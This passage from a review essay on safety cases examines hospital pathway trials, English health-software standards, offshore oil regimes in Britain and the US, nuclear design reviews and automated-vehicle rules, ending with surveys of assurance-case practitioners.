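| Pages including summary and appendices | 43 | 14–360 | 13 |
| Hazards or ways the pathway could fail | 22 | 5–99 | 11 |
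| Hazards rated "high-risk" | 7.5 | 4–36 | 8 |
| Measures chosen for tracking safety | 5.5 | 3–13 | 12 |

A team that listed 99 hazards may have had a more dangerous pathway than a team that listed five, or it may have searched more thoroughly or split the same problems into more entries. Each team studied its own hospital, so it's impossible to tell from the figures which explanation is right.

The 13 safety cases listed hazards and gave some evidence, but none made an unambiguous safety claim supported by a strong confidence argument. Some teams instead listed what they had done during the project. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes, but drew no conclusion about the pathway as a whole. No team explicitly discussed whether the risks were ALARP.

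### Hazards that teams could find but not fix

Finding hazards in advance was the part of the method that transferred best. Project teams generally thought the structured analysis gave them important new insights. One participant had worked in the hospital for years and was surprised to learn what colleagues actually did. People also liked seeing the whole pathway instead of one department's part.

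The work was still hard because a pathway has no obvious boundaries and can involve dozens of devices, computer systems, guidelines and meetings. Teams could assess many of these one at a time, but found it much harder to work out how they affected each other. Nobody checked the hazard lists against a second team's analysis or against later accidents, so the results show that staff found hazards they hadn't known about, but give little indication of how many they missed.

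The process broke down when someone had to fix the problems. Teams could often deal with poor planning, bad communication and unclear responsibilities. They could not hire more staff, make separate computer systems exchange data, or speed up the discharge of patients who needed care elsewhere. Instead, they often relied on weaker measures such as training and new procedures. The hospital's board could not solve some of these problems either, because they required money and coordination from the wider health service.

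This largely explains the missing ALARP arguments. A ward team with no control over staffing can't offer an extra nurse or argue that the cost of one would be grossly disproportionate.

Even a board with enough money would have had no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, want healthcare to develop its own standard. They point out that a health service has to treat an ageing population on a budget set by the government, so money spent on one group of patients is unavailable for others.

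Lack of skill probably contributed too. In the industries that developed these techniques, highly trained engineers design the risk controls. The hospital teams had to learn to analyse risks, structure an argument and present evidence, mostly on top of their normal jobs. Liberati and colleagues report that the teams described hazards much better than they argued for safety, as one would expect from people who know their workplace well but have never written a safety argument. A safety engineer could have improved the documents, but would have had no more power than the ward staff to fill vacant posts.

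### Safety cases as pleas for resources

Some teams also used the safety case to seek attention and money from senior managers, hoping that a systematic account of the dangers would persuade them. One team reported in its safety case that the pathway could fail in 99 ways, was still unacceptably unreliable, and needed radical redesign. Another team told its board that its processes were unsafe.

This was honest, and a board ought to know such things. But a hospital team that wants more staff has a reason to make its pathway look dangerous, unlike an oil company, which needs permission to operate and so has a reason to make its platform look safe. Reviewers trained to spot excessive optimism could miss exaggerated risks.

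The documents may also have left out some of the hardest problems. Observers at one meeting noted that staff did not write down some of their ideas for changes, because they knew they could never make those changes.

One senior leader said that an unsafe system would always take priority over cost, but others couldn't see what a safety case added to the hospital's *risk register*, its existing list of risks and the action taken on each. Hospitals also mostly respond to harm after it happens, so a predicted hazard had to compete for money with one that had already injured someone. One leader compared this to councils that wait for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing.

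The programme's backers had expected it to help that the hazards were hypothetical. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* says that staff may find imagined failures less daunting to discuss than real ones, because nobody is to blame. That may well be true on the ward, but a board could also put off dealing with the hazards more easily because they were hypothetical.

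Leaders also objected to writing safety cases for only some of a hospital's hundreds of connected pathways. If only one pathway has a safety case, the board must by law act on the risks it reveals, and may take money from a more dangerous pathway that nobody has analysed. Writing a safety case for every pathway would avoid this, but one leader thought no one would read them all. Offshore operators have fewer, larger installations and write a safety case for each, so their managers don't face the problem in the same form. Liberati and colleagues suggest that hospitals need a better way to prioritise risks, and warn that the usual tables of severity against likelihood may be flawed.

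### What the trial left out

The programme had no comparison group, and the evaluation could provide little evidence on whether patients came to less harm. Some sites claimed improvements, but statistical checks did not always support them.

Much of what staff valued came from mapping the pathway and talking to colleagues, before anyone wrote a safety argument. Another hospital might have learned just as much by spending the same time on those activities and skipping the safety case, but the trial had no comparison group to test this. It therefore supports structured hazard analysis in hospitals more strongly than it supports safety cases.

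Better evidence should be possible in hospitals. Sujan and Habli note that hospitals harm patients often enough for researchers to count the cases, whereas aircraft losses are too rare for that. A study could train some wards to write safety cases, give others the same time for ordinary safety work, and compare medication errors a year later.

The trial also had no regulator. Liberati and colleagues say that senior leaders may therefore have felt little pressure to act, and they call the trial essentially a feasibility study, so its result should be read with caution. But Lord Cullen wrote in his report on Piper Alpha that a safety case should first assure the operator itself and satisfy the regulator second, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) recall in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*. The hospital trial did test that first purpose, and the managers who received the cases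 were often unconvinced or unable to act. A regulator could have made boards take the documents more seriously, but it could not have provided the missing staff.

### A cautious recommendation and a reply

Sujan and colleagues had asked whether healthcare should borrow the method. They reviewed its use in cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. In early 2011, specialists in each industry wrote quick summaries of the literature, and two other experts checked each one. People from industry and healthcare then discussed the results at a workshop.

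They suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks clearly, rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks were acceptable. Hospitals arguably had less mature safety management than the six industries, and staff might see the safety case as one more document to produce. The recommendation fits the trial, where teams were good at describing risks but poor at showing that they had controlled them.

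The match is not independent confirmation, because the review appeared after the testing phase had finished and two of its authors, Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, were part of the Safer Clinical Systems team. The review also looked only at areas where safety cases already played an important part in assessing safety, so it could collect lessons from people who used them but could not compare those industries with similar ones that did not use them. The reviewers wanted more research on both effectiveness and cost.

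Sujan and Habli (2023) still argue in *Changing the patient safety mindset*, an editorial published after the evaluation, that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. The editorial's catalogue record includes a declaration of their connection with the programme. They know the method better than most of its critics do, but they also have a stake in its success.

The two sides partly agree. Liberati and colleagues also see promise in the approach, and Sujan and Habli had argued in 2021 that, at least in the short term, healthcare should use safety cases for improvement rather than as a compulsory regulatory tool. In the same paper, Sujan and Habli cited five conditions for a successful safety-case regime from an Australian report and said that most health systems do not meet them. The conditions are an established way of managing risk, a legal requirement to make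 the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty of care on the operator.

The hospital trial clearly lacked the two conditions that involved a regulator. But England already had safety cases backed by law for one part of healthcare.

### Compulsory safety cases for health software

Two English standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require clinical safety cases for health software, such as electronic patient records and prescribing systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018.

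The division of labour between manufacturers and hospitals resembles the railway scheme of generic and specific safety cases. A manufacturer writes one safety case that every customer of its product can use. Each hospital then has to write its own, because a prescribing system that works well on one ward may confuse staff on another. At both the manufacturer and the hospital, the work is led by a *clinical safety officer*, an experienced clinician with some training in clinical safety.

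*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. The team defines the system and where staff will use it, identifies hazards such as a patient receiving too much of a drug, estimates each risk, and adds controls. It records the details in a hazard log, then writes a report arguing that the evidence is good enough. The work should continue after installation because real use may reveal hazards that the team missed.

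The test for accepting a remaining risk is adapted to medicine. A risk is acceptable if it falls within a target that the organisation set in advance, such as "low" or "medium" in a table of severity against likelihood. If it doesn't, and no further control is practicable, the organisation can still accept it if the clinical benefits outweigh it. For example, replacing an old records system might carry a high risk for a few weeks but leave patients better off afterwards. Software teams therefore have a rule for deciding which risks to accept, unlike the pathway teams.

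Habli, White and colleagues held three workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers and reviewed the safety case reports for 20 systems. They found that organisations followed a systematic process and involved clinicians closely. The weaknesses were shallow or unclear hazard analysis and too little support from the organisation, made worse by a lack of funding. Practitioners also had almost no good published examples to learn from. Two of the five authors worked at NHS Digital, the public body that supported the standards, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problems.

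A national investigation into *smart infusion pumps*, which check doses against a stored library of drugs, shows what a hospital could miss without this work. According to Sujan and Habli, the hospitals investigators visited did not properly understand who would use the pumps or how the pumps would work with other computer systems. A hospital's drug library could also confuse doctors about drug concentrations if it wasn't standardised. The manufacturer can't answer these questions in its own safety case because the answers depend on the hospital.

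### How many organisations comply

For years nobody knew how many organisations followed the standards, because no central body kept track. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information law to find out. In early 2025 they wrote to 239 NHS organisations in England: hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and the *integrated care boards* that plan local services. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 of them reported how many digital technologies they used. The total was 14,747, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

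Not every organisation could answer every question, so the percentages below have slightly different bases and add up to a little over 100%.

| Safety cases on record | Share of technologies |
|---|---|
| Both the manufacturer's and the user's | 17.3% |
| Only the manufacturer's (DCB0129) | 8.7% |
| Only the user's (DCB0160) | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

In the median trust, 24.5% of technologies had both. Thirteen organisations reported both for every technology they used, but eight of these were integrated care boards, which typically had only about three technologies. Five of the 111 provider trusts that gave enough data were fully compliant. One of the five used 50 technologies, the most of any fully compliant trust, so compliance is possible on that scale.

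The widely reported figure of more than 10,000 unassured technologies is an extrapolation. The organisations that answered every question reported 5,982. The true total could be higher, because some organisations did not reply and others had no central list of their systems. Organisations also disagreed about what to count. One trust reported three technologies and another 1,115, and one organisation thought the standards covered only its five core patient-record systems. The pathway teams had similar trouble deciding where their system ended.

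Data on suppliers are much weaker. Hospitals had no evidence of a manufacturer's safety case for 74.7% of the technologies, though some of these safety cases may have existed. One organisation said it didn't request or record the document when buying software, because suppliers should provide it anyway. Others had asked and received nothing. Oskrochi and colleagues recommend a public register of manufacturers' safety cases, which would help to distinguish bad record-keeping from missing safety work.

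Some of the missing documents concern old software. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and give examples of faults that stayed hidden for years. In one, errors in a calculator called QRISK2 put patients in the wrong risk group from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. These examples show that a record without known problems can be misleading, but not how common hidden faults are or whether a safety case would have found the QRISK2 errors.

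Oskrochi and two co-authors have business interests in digital health, and he and one of those two work in consultancy that sells clinical safety services. They could therefore gain if hospitals did more of this work. But the figures come from the hospitals, which had no reason to make themselves look worse.

### A duty with little enforcement

The standards are compulsory only in a weak sense. Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements, but NHS England explains that health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. In 2021, Sujan and Habli reported that the authorities enforced them only for systems connected directly to national infrastructure. So for most software, a hospital could leave out the safety case without anyone outside noticing.

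No law required the pathway safety cases in the earlier trial, and no regulator reviewed them. Either absence might explain the trial's results. The software standards show that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks that it is met. Neither programme had a competent regulator with real powers, so the evidence doesn't show what one could achieve.

Staffing is the other obvious constraint. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release of August 2026, reports that a follow-up to the survey found trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust reported 107 technologies, so each full-time officer would have to look after about 80, with less than three working days a year for each. Even that overstates the time available, because most officers had other duties. Eleven organisations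 had made the job part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse, which gives the officer authority but very little time.

The follow-up lists poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and ineffective checking as further causes. These explanations come from short written comments in the survey, without interviews to test them, but they agree with the view within the profession. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the safety officers' council, told Digital Health News in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* that the findings were "alarming but not surprising", because the number of officers had not kept up with the technology.

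NHS England is now revising the standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The focus groups, which included manufacturers as well as hospitals, all wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They also asked for better tracking of compliance, clearer consequences for ignoring the rules, and requirements that vary with the level of risk.

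Since July 2025 the law has allowed the government to issue information standards that health bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has also allowed these standards to bind software suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 to use these powers, but the existing versions do not.

Stronger enforcement would almost certainly increase the number of safety cases. Whether it would make patients safer depends partly on what inspectors check. Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents without judging their quality, and they know of hospitals that barely changed a template or adopted another organisation's safety case without adapting it to their own wards. The current standards include no way to audit quality, and a clinical safety officer can qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. If the new rules only require a document, overworked officers will be able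 to comply most quickly by copying one.

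## National regimes compared: offshore oil, nuclear reactors and automated vehicles

English hospitals must write safety cases for their software, but hardly anyone checks them. Britain enforces safety cases much more strictly for offshore oil. Since the end of 1995, no platform has been allowed to operate in British waters until a specialist regulator has accepted its safety case. Several governments have studied this regime, and some have copied it.

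A regime can transfer from one country to another in three senses. The second country can copy the law, its regulator can recognise an approval given abroad, or its people can become safer, as people did where the law began. Any of these can happen without the others. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| | Has the law spread? | Does one country's approval count in another? | Has the safety effect recurred? |
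|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | Yes, to Australia and the European Union; the US adopted only part of it | Each regulator decides for itself | Unknown, and uncertain even in Britain |
| Nuclear reactors | Britain and the US keep separate systems | In part: they use each other's reviews but decide separately | Accidents are too rare to say |
| Automated vehicles | The United Nations adopted common rules in June 2026 | Under one of the two new UN rules, but not the other | Too early to say |

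### The British offshore regime

Britain first regulated offshore oil with detailed rules. The drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing 13 people, and in 1971 Parliament gave ministers the power to write safety regulations for the industry. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, recounts that officials took until 1980 to finish them. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the biggest North Sea platforms were already producing oil. The department that enforced the rules also licensed the drilling, so it had a reason not to slow the work down.

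Department of Energy inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1988, a few weeks before the platform exploded. Lord Cullen's inquiry judged their inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety. He recommended moving offshore safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and introducing safety cases.

Under the 1992 regulations, an operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must also show that its management and auditing are adequate. An operator that ignores its own safety case can face prosecution.

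By March 1995, HSE's reviewers had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

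The deadline forced some compromises. Baily of HSE wrote in Oil & Gas Journal that inspectors accepted many safety cases based on improvements that operators had promised but not yet finished. A platform with an accepted safety case in 1995 had therefore not necessarily reached ALARP.

### Copies, relatives and what has to come with the law

Australia has a regime similar to Britain's, perhaps partly because Peter Wilkinson worked on both. He regulated North Sea platforms for HSE from 1991 to 2001 and helped to develop the British system, then became the main architect of Australia's offshore safety authority. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says that both countries rely heavily on a regulator that challenges the safety case rigorously. A government that had only the text of the British regulations would have had to work this out for itself.

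Norway's system developed separately. The *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating hotel for oil workers, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, and the accident did much to shape Norwegian regulation. Norway also sets goals and makes operators responsible for meeting them. Its regulator consents to the main stages of an operator's work and supervises how the operator controls risk, but it does not accept or reject a British-style safety case.

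The European Union adopted the British idea in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, and required similar safety documents across its offshore industry. Britain then had to amend its own regulations to cover major environmental damage.

Safety-case legislation is easy to copy, but in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), the Australian sociologist Hopkins writes that many countries have made the serious error of thinking that copying it is enough. He sets out the same five conditions that Sujan and Habli found most health systems did not meet. Three of these conditions explain much of the difference between Britain and the US.

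A safety-case regulator needs experts who can argue with a company's risk managers as equals. They also have to visit the platform and check that the controls described in the safety case work. These experts are expensive, so a government that adopts a safety-case law without raising inspectors' pay may end up with a regulator that approves safety cases without properly checking them.

Workers should help write the safety case, and inspectors should consult workers' elected representatives. Unions often complain that this does not happen. Even in Britain, a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's evaluation found that almost a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote them. Still, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case reassured them that companies were managing or reducing risks.

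The law should also impose a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which gives inspectors something to enforce when no specific rule applies. Hopkins illustrates this with BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. American regulators later proposed a further $87 million in fines, partly because older relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice". Under a British-style duty, the dispute would have been about whether BP could reasonably have upgraded the valves.

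### The American argument after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. A presidential commission recommended that the US develop something like the North Sea safety case. Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against it in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011).

One of her objections is that British safety cases are confidential, so outsiders such as academics and campaigners can't check them, whereas comparable American environmental permits are public. This is a serious objection. Confidentiality also hinders research, because nobody outside the companies and HSE can easily compare a good safety case with a bad one and see whether the platforms differ.

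She also argues, less convincingly, that the British system tolerates too much risk, criticising a limit of one death per 1,000 workers a year. A worker exposed to that risk for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of being killed, which is high. But the figure is the most that HSE would normally tolerate, and operators below it must still reduce risks to ALARP.

Her comparison of costs has a similar problem. HSE guidance values a life at £1 million, or about $1.6 million at the time, and Steinzor treats this as the most an operator has to spend to save one. She contrasts it with the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $8.8 million. Yet she also reports that the offshore test generally uses six times the value of a life, which would be about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

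Steinzor's point about staffing is much harder to answer. The US had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities, one for every 63. *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) gives a similar US ratio of one to 56, compared with about one to three in Britain. The US would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors to match Britain's ratio, and Steinzor did not expect Congress to pay for them.

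Steinzor and Paterson disagree most about an audit that HSE published in 2007. Inspectors examined about 100 British installations and found the plant in generally poor condition on more than half of them. Systems meant to keep smoke and gas out of the crew's refuge failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Steinzor takes these findings as evidence that safety cases had not made companies maintain their equipment.

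Paterson agrees that the findings are troubling, but blames how companies and regulators applied the system. He also asks what would replace it, since no regulator could write detailed rules for every part of such a complex industry. He thinks the US could learn from the British regime, but does not recommend copying it wholesale.

The audit partly supports both. More than ten years of accepted safety cases had not prevented serious neglect, but the regulator found it before a disaster occurred. An American regulator with one inspector for every 63 facilities might not have found it in time.

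Deepwater Horizon also casts doubt on the idea that companies carry good practice abroad. In HSE's evaluation, 15 of 16 oil companies said the British regulations had benefited their operations overseas, and three large companies said they used the safety-case approach worldwide. But BP had years of experience under the British regime, and Steinzor asks why it did not behave better in the Gulf. One possible answer is that a company prepares more carefully when it expects HSE to question it, and that it lacks this incentive outside Britain.

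The US borrowed only part of the approach. It required operators to adopt a Safety and Environmental Management System, which *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes as mimicking many principles of the North Sea regimes. The system includes a hazard analysis, but operators could start work without the regulator accepting a safety case. Hopkins quotes the regulator's director as saying that the agency would carry out "very few audits" itself, so that companies would take responsibility. Given these differences, if American accident rates had stayed the same afterwards, that would have been little evidence against the British version.

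### Did the British regime reduce accidents?

Rushby's figure of a 75% fall in reportable accidents has no comparison group. Another cited figure, from HSE's evaluation, is a prediction that deaths on 13 installations would fall by 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. The prediction used the operators' own estimates of risk and depended on them finishing their planned improvements. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the predicted reduction, and their operators were already modifying them, partly for commercial reasons.

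Some improvements also came before the regulations. Oil & Gas Journal reports that by November 1991 companies had checked 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them. Cullen had already recommended safety cases by then, so companies may have been preparing for the new law or trying to avoid another Piper Alpha.

Leaks of oil and gas provide more data, and they matter because a leak can cause an explosion, as one did on Piper Alpha. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for water depth and the location, age and type of each installation, they found that leaks fell by about 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They attribute the fall to efforts by companies and the regulator in line with the safety-case regime.

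The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, leaks stayed within about 8% of their 1995 level until 2004, then fell to roughly 60% of that level by 2008. The drop began about ten years after the regulations took effect and soon after an HSE inspection campaign aimed specifically at leaks. The drop might be a delayed effect of safety cases, but the campaign is at least as plausible a cause. The same model puts leaks in 2011 at almost five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data.

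When Acheampong and colleagues include oil prices, the estimated decline shrinks to 0.8% a year and is no longer statistically significant. Prices mostly rose over the period, so their effect is hard to separate from that of gradual improvement. The study also had no figures for maintenance spending, no period before the regime and no other country for comparison.

Comparisons between countries don't provide much better evidence. Steinzor's table combines three years of figures that drilling companies reported voluntarily to their trade association.

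| 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Recordable injuries, including deaths | 651 | 505 |
| Lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours, lowest and highest year | 0.15–0.28 | 0.27–0.41 |

American waters look worse for deaths and for injuries overall, but better for injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. That may be because European doctors are more willing to sign people off. The difference in deaths could be due to chance. If six deaths fell at random between two groups of equal size, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The European column also combines countries with different regimes.

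The table stops just before Deepwater Horizon, which would raise the American death toll from 5 to 16. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, said the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea, according to OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*. Even if that is right, the laws may not explain the whole gap, because the two regions also differ in their platforms, workforces and companies.

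By contrast, Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that British figures do not support her claim. However, the figures he points to start in the late 1990s, several years after the change, so they can't show its effect. Wilkinson accepts that major accidents are too rare to settle the argument.

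E&P's *Changing world creates new perspective* reports that the consultancy DNV compared the American and Norwegian regimes for the Norwegian oil industry, but said it had not assessed whether either was effective. HSE's review of its 2015 regulations found the British regime still "fit for purpose", relying mainly on surveys, interviews and workshops with people who work under the regime or enforce it.

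### Why accident counts rarely decide the matter

Suppose that a safety-case regime halves the rate of major accidents, from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 installations a year. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of *installation-years* needed under each regime (one installation operating for one year) is

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000`

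The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The sum of the two rates measures how much the counts vary by chance, because the variance of a rare event's count is about equal to its average. The denominator is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to find, so detecting a small difference between small rates takes a lot of data.

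The Los Angeles Times reported that the US had about ten times as many installations as Britain, which would give Britain about 350. Those 350 would take 134 years to accumulate 47,000 installation-years. A comparison with the much larger American fleet would still take about 54 years, even though the extra American data would partly make up for the shortage of British data. By then, engineers would have replaced most of the equipment and lawmakers would probably have changed both regimes.

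Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumptions that accidents are independent and that only the regime differs between the groups. Accidents on the scale of Piper Alpha are also much rarer than one per 1,000 installation-years. If the rate were one per 10,000, the study would need ten times as much data. Twenty years without a disaster is therefore little evidence that a country's regime is better than its neighbour's.

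Leaks are common enough to study. Britain recorded 4,294 between 1992 and 2012, or about 215 a year. With 350 installations, the same formula shows that a study would need only 77 installation-years in each group to detect a halving of the leak rate. Leaks tend to cluster on particular installations, so the number needed might be closer to 300, but that is still less than a year of British operations.

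*Leading indicators* can give an even earlier warning, because they measure conditions that might cause an accident. Examples are overdue maintenance, failed tests of emergency valves and surveys of how seriously crews take safety. The 2007 audit gave this kind of warning when it showed that emergency equipment was deteriorating, although the count of major disasters was still zero.

Comparing regimes by such measures is valid only if the measures are linked to disasters in the same way everywhere, which may not be true. A regulator might get crews to fix small leaks without helping them escape a fire. Companies under pressure to reduce leaks might also leave some unreported. Large leaks are harder to hide, so it is reassuring that major British leaks also fell, from an average of 19 in 1997–98 to fewer than four in 2011–12.

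Survey results need particularly careful interpretation. Acheampong and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which platforms with more leaks had worse safety-climate scores. Poor attitudes may have caused the leaks, but the leaks happened in the 12 months before the survey, so they may instead have lowered the crew's opinion of their managers. Surveying crews first and counting leaks afterwards would be a better test.

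Companies record many minor injuries, but these are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, since a company can stop people slipping on wet decks and still have a dangerous well. Although Steinzor and Wilkinson disagree about safety cases, both warn against using everyday injuries to judge that risk.

### Reactor designs and second approvals

Transfer between countries in the nuclear industry usually involves a reactor design that another country has already reviewed. Britain examines new designs in a Generic Design Assessment, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators can carry out before anyone has chosen a site. Acceptance works rather like a generic railway safety case, and the company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence.

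Designs approved abroad have still had to go through this process. The French-designed EPR was already under construction in Finland and France when British regulators assessed it. They were concerned that its computerised control and safety systems were not independent enough, and the designers added a non-computerised backup. French and Finnish regulators shared the concern, but the three countries did not all adopt the same solution. The British regulators accepted the design in December 2012.

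Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor took longer. American regulators certified the current version in December 2011. British regulators gave it interim acceptance that same month, with 51 issues outstanding, and final acceptance in March 2017. The second review required less time than these dates suggest, because Westinghouse stopped work for several years while it had no British customer.

A vendor in this position can reuse much of its evidence, such as tests and calculations, but has to argue parts of its case again. American certification shows that a design complies with American rules. A British assessor also wants to know whether the vendor could reasonably have reduced the risk further, which an American application doesn't necessarily show. The makers of the railway computer had a similar problem when they tried to move it to aircraft.

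Nuclear regulators now want to avoid repeating each other's work. In March 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators signed an agreement under which they "may" take each other's results into account, according to the NRC, the American regulator. A British–American arrangement of September 2025 goes further, with targets of completing design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators renew transatlantic agreement* (2025).

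Under the terms as the NRC describes them, the American and British regulators will each lead on some parts of a review and recognise each other's assessments. When one has already assessed a design, the other will use as much of that work as it can. But each must still check that it is complying with its own law and make its own decision, so the approval of one does not bind the other.

The arrangement should work best for technical findings. If American reviewers have confirmed that a valve closes within two seconds, the same valve will close as quickly in Britain. A judgement that the whole plant is safe enough is harder to reuse, since the two countries apply different legal tests. ONR also has to decide how thoroughly to check American work, because checking everything would save no time, while checking very little may miss mistakes that the American reviewers also missed.

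TerraPower's Natrium reactor could be an early test. In March 2024 the company applied to build one in Wyoming. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR planned to work with the NRC on any British assessment. TerraPower submitted the design for British review in June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Two steps forward for U.K. advanced nuclear* (2026). If the regulators meet their two-year target, they should finish around mid-2028.

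Other countries may follow the same approach. In August 2026, ONR (2026) announced an International Atomic Energy Agency toolkit to help regulators handle their differences and use each other's reviews. The toolkit cites ONR's practice of recording where its assessments rely on foreign work. Researchers could use those records to see which findings transferred easily, which ones ONR had to examine again, and whether regulators saved effort. The records would not show whether the reactors were safer.

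### Automated vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising cars that drive themselves. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and a company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act leaves much of the detail, including what evidence a company must submit, to later regulations, so any duty to write a full safety case would come from them. The government has been aiming to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

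The United Nations rules are more explicit about safety cases. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two sets, with similar technical requirements: a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the first requires of a manufacturer:

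- a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the vehicle can safely perform the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use

A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March 2026 meeting. This approach suits a car that will face situations no test designer thought of, but it makes approval depend more on the assessor's judgement. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires at least the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". The British Act uses almost the same words. Two assessors could disagree about how careful such a driver is.

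The two sets of rules differ in their legal effect. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 international agreement to which the US belongs. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put it into effect through its domestic process. An approval in one country would not bind another.

UN Regulation 185 is a rule for approving vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries that apply a regulation generally accept each other's approvals. Britain, Japan and the European Union belong to the agreement, but the US does not. Even among members, recognition applies to the vehicle and does not replace national traffic law, so a car with a Japanese approval would still need separate British authorisation to drive itself on British roads.

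Mutual recognition has worked for parts such as headlamps because two competent laboratories should measure the same brightness. It is riskier for safety cases, since competent people can disagree about the same argument. A manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell the car in every country that applies the regulation.

Researchers should eventually be able to check whether some authorities accept weaker safety cases for automated cars than others do, because cars crash far more often than oil platforms explode and manufacturers will have to report on vehicles in use. If cars approved by one authority crash more often than similar cars approved elsewhere, on the same kinds of road, that authority is probably accepting weaker safety cases.

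## Adoption by organisations: interviews, compliance records and inquiries

Adoption alone is weak evidence that a method works, so how organisations use their safety cases matters more. Regulators' decisions, accident inquiries and interviews with practitioners provide some evidence of this use.

### What practitioners report

*Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), a report for NASA, describes twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields. The examples show that engineers can write assurance cases for very different systems, but they don't show how often the method succeeds.

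The same three researchers later examined seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, partly by interviewing practitioners. Practitioners can say fairly reliably whether a safety case took longer than planned, but they can only guess whether the system would have been more dangerous without it.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 practitioners about their everyday work. The practitioners averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine had worked on assurance cases for cars. Two analysts sorted the answers into categories.

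| What practitioners described | Number out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Writing assurance cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract | 12 |
| Writing them to set out the argument in an organised way | 12 |
| Writing them as a "live" model to update as the system changes | 6 |
| Using review to judge confidence | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checking the case against a checklist | 9 |
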